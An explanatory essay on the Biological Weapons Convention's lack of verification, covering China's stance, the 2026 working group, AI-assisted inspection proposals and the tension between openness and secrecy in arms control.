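The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and had 189 members by the end of 2025. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. The United States accepted a treaty without them, partly because it had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and thought such weapons had little military value. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but the United States, China and the other three permanent members can each veto an investigation.

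The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons program. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

In the 1990s the treaty's members began negotiating a protocol to add checks. Countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories, and a new organization would have visited them and investigated suspected violations. The Bush administration rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the checks would put American companies' trade secrets and the country's biological defenses at risk without catching cheats. Other governments also had objections, but the talks could not continue without the United States.

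These two American complaints were hard to satisfy together, because inspectors with more access would have caught more cheats but also seen more secrets.

### What does China want?

China officially supports verifying the treaty, contrary to Badea and Feeney's claim that it and the United States are the main opponents of verification. In *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs states that China regretted the failure of the protocol and wants to prepare for new negotiations. In a paper submitted to the treaty's working group, China called a verification mechanism the most effective way to ensure compliance and build trust.

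China risks little by supporting verification in principle while other countries block it. China refused the Wuhan audits in 2021, which is a reason to doubt that it would welcome strong inspections. The best test would be an offer specifying which Chinese laboratories inspectors could enter and with how much notice.

The working group has been discussing ways to strengthen the treaty since 2023. According to Richard Guthrie's daily reports for CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), most members broadly supported the draft in August, but Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned whether verification measures should be legally binding and proposed deleting a mention of the Tianjin guidelines.

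By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on about 93.5% of the text. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that they still disagreed about export controls on biological materials and technology. The group's last session is due to run from December 7 to 11, and any member can block its report. Even if the group succeeds, the treaty won't gain inspectors immediately, because the draft mostly provides for further discussion of verification.

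### Could AI check for biological weapons?

On September 23, 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI system for verification. The proposal was a surprise after more than two decades of American opposition to verification. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) notes that Trump spent less than two minutes on it and gave little detail. NTI welcomed the proposal, and Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the treaty's members to use the political opening instead of studying the details.

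There is little sign that either country has been able to check the other's compliance. Guthrie's reports on the August 2026 session mention no American plan for an AI system. The American questions about legally binding measures also suggest that the US position has changed less than the speech implied.

AI could still help by searching scientific papers, trade records and countries' own declarations for inconsistencies. But violations are probably rare, so most of the laboratories it flagged could be innocent. Suppose that 5 of 10,000 laboratories were making weapons, and that a system flagged 90% of those and only 1% of the innocent ones. It would flag four or five guilty laboratories and about 100 innocent ones. Inspectors would still have to visit them, so AI could help inspectors choose where to go but could not replace them.

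Some experts doubt that an agreement on AI and biological weapons is realistic. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) calls proposals to control the use of AI for making such weapons "disconnected from reality".

### Openness and secrecy

The dispute over the 2001 protocol reflects a general problem. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan's model includes the money and effort spent on monitoring but not this risk, so real agreements could be harder to sustain than it predicts.

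An inspector in a biology laboratory might learn how a company makes a drug or which diseases an army can't yet protect its soldiers against. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country cover sensitive equipment during some inspections. The same approach could work for biology, but the more a laboratory hid, the less the visit would reassure the other country.

AI may offer better ways to protect secrets during compliance checks. A trusted data center could check a company's records and report only whether the company had broken the rules. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that the two countries jointly build an AI system that would examine a secret model and reveal only the result. Each country would have to be confident that the other had not tampered with the system, which could require a separate inspection. A simpler precaution is to build AI data centers away from military bases,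 so that inspectors see less that is unrelated to the agreement.

American companies have more to lose if inspectors copy advanced methods, while China may fear that a detailed count of its chips would show Washington where US export controls were working. Each country could therefore prefer weak inspections of itself, even if it wanted strong inspections of the other.

### Cooperation that needs no inspectors

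Verification matters most when one country would lose by keeping a promise that the other broke, as in a pause on AI training. It matters much less for synthesis screening and the bans on pregnancies from edited embryos, which each country has its own reasons to maintain. No inspector could check the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons, but it is still useful because neither country has much to gain by breaking it.

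Exchanging safety standards and incident warnings doesn't require inspectors either, since the receiving country can investigate the information before acting on it. Countries can also report on their own laboratories. Since 1989, China has sent members of the Biological Weapons Convention yearly reports that cover its most secure laboratories and its biological defense research. Other governments can't confirm that such reports are complete, but they can compare them with scientific papers and earlier reports and ask about discrepancies.
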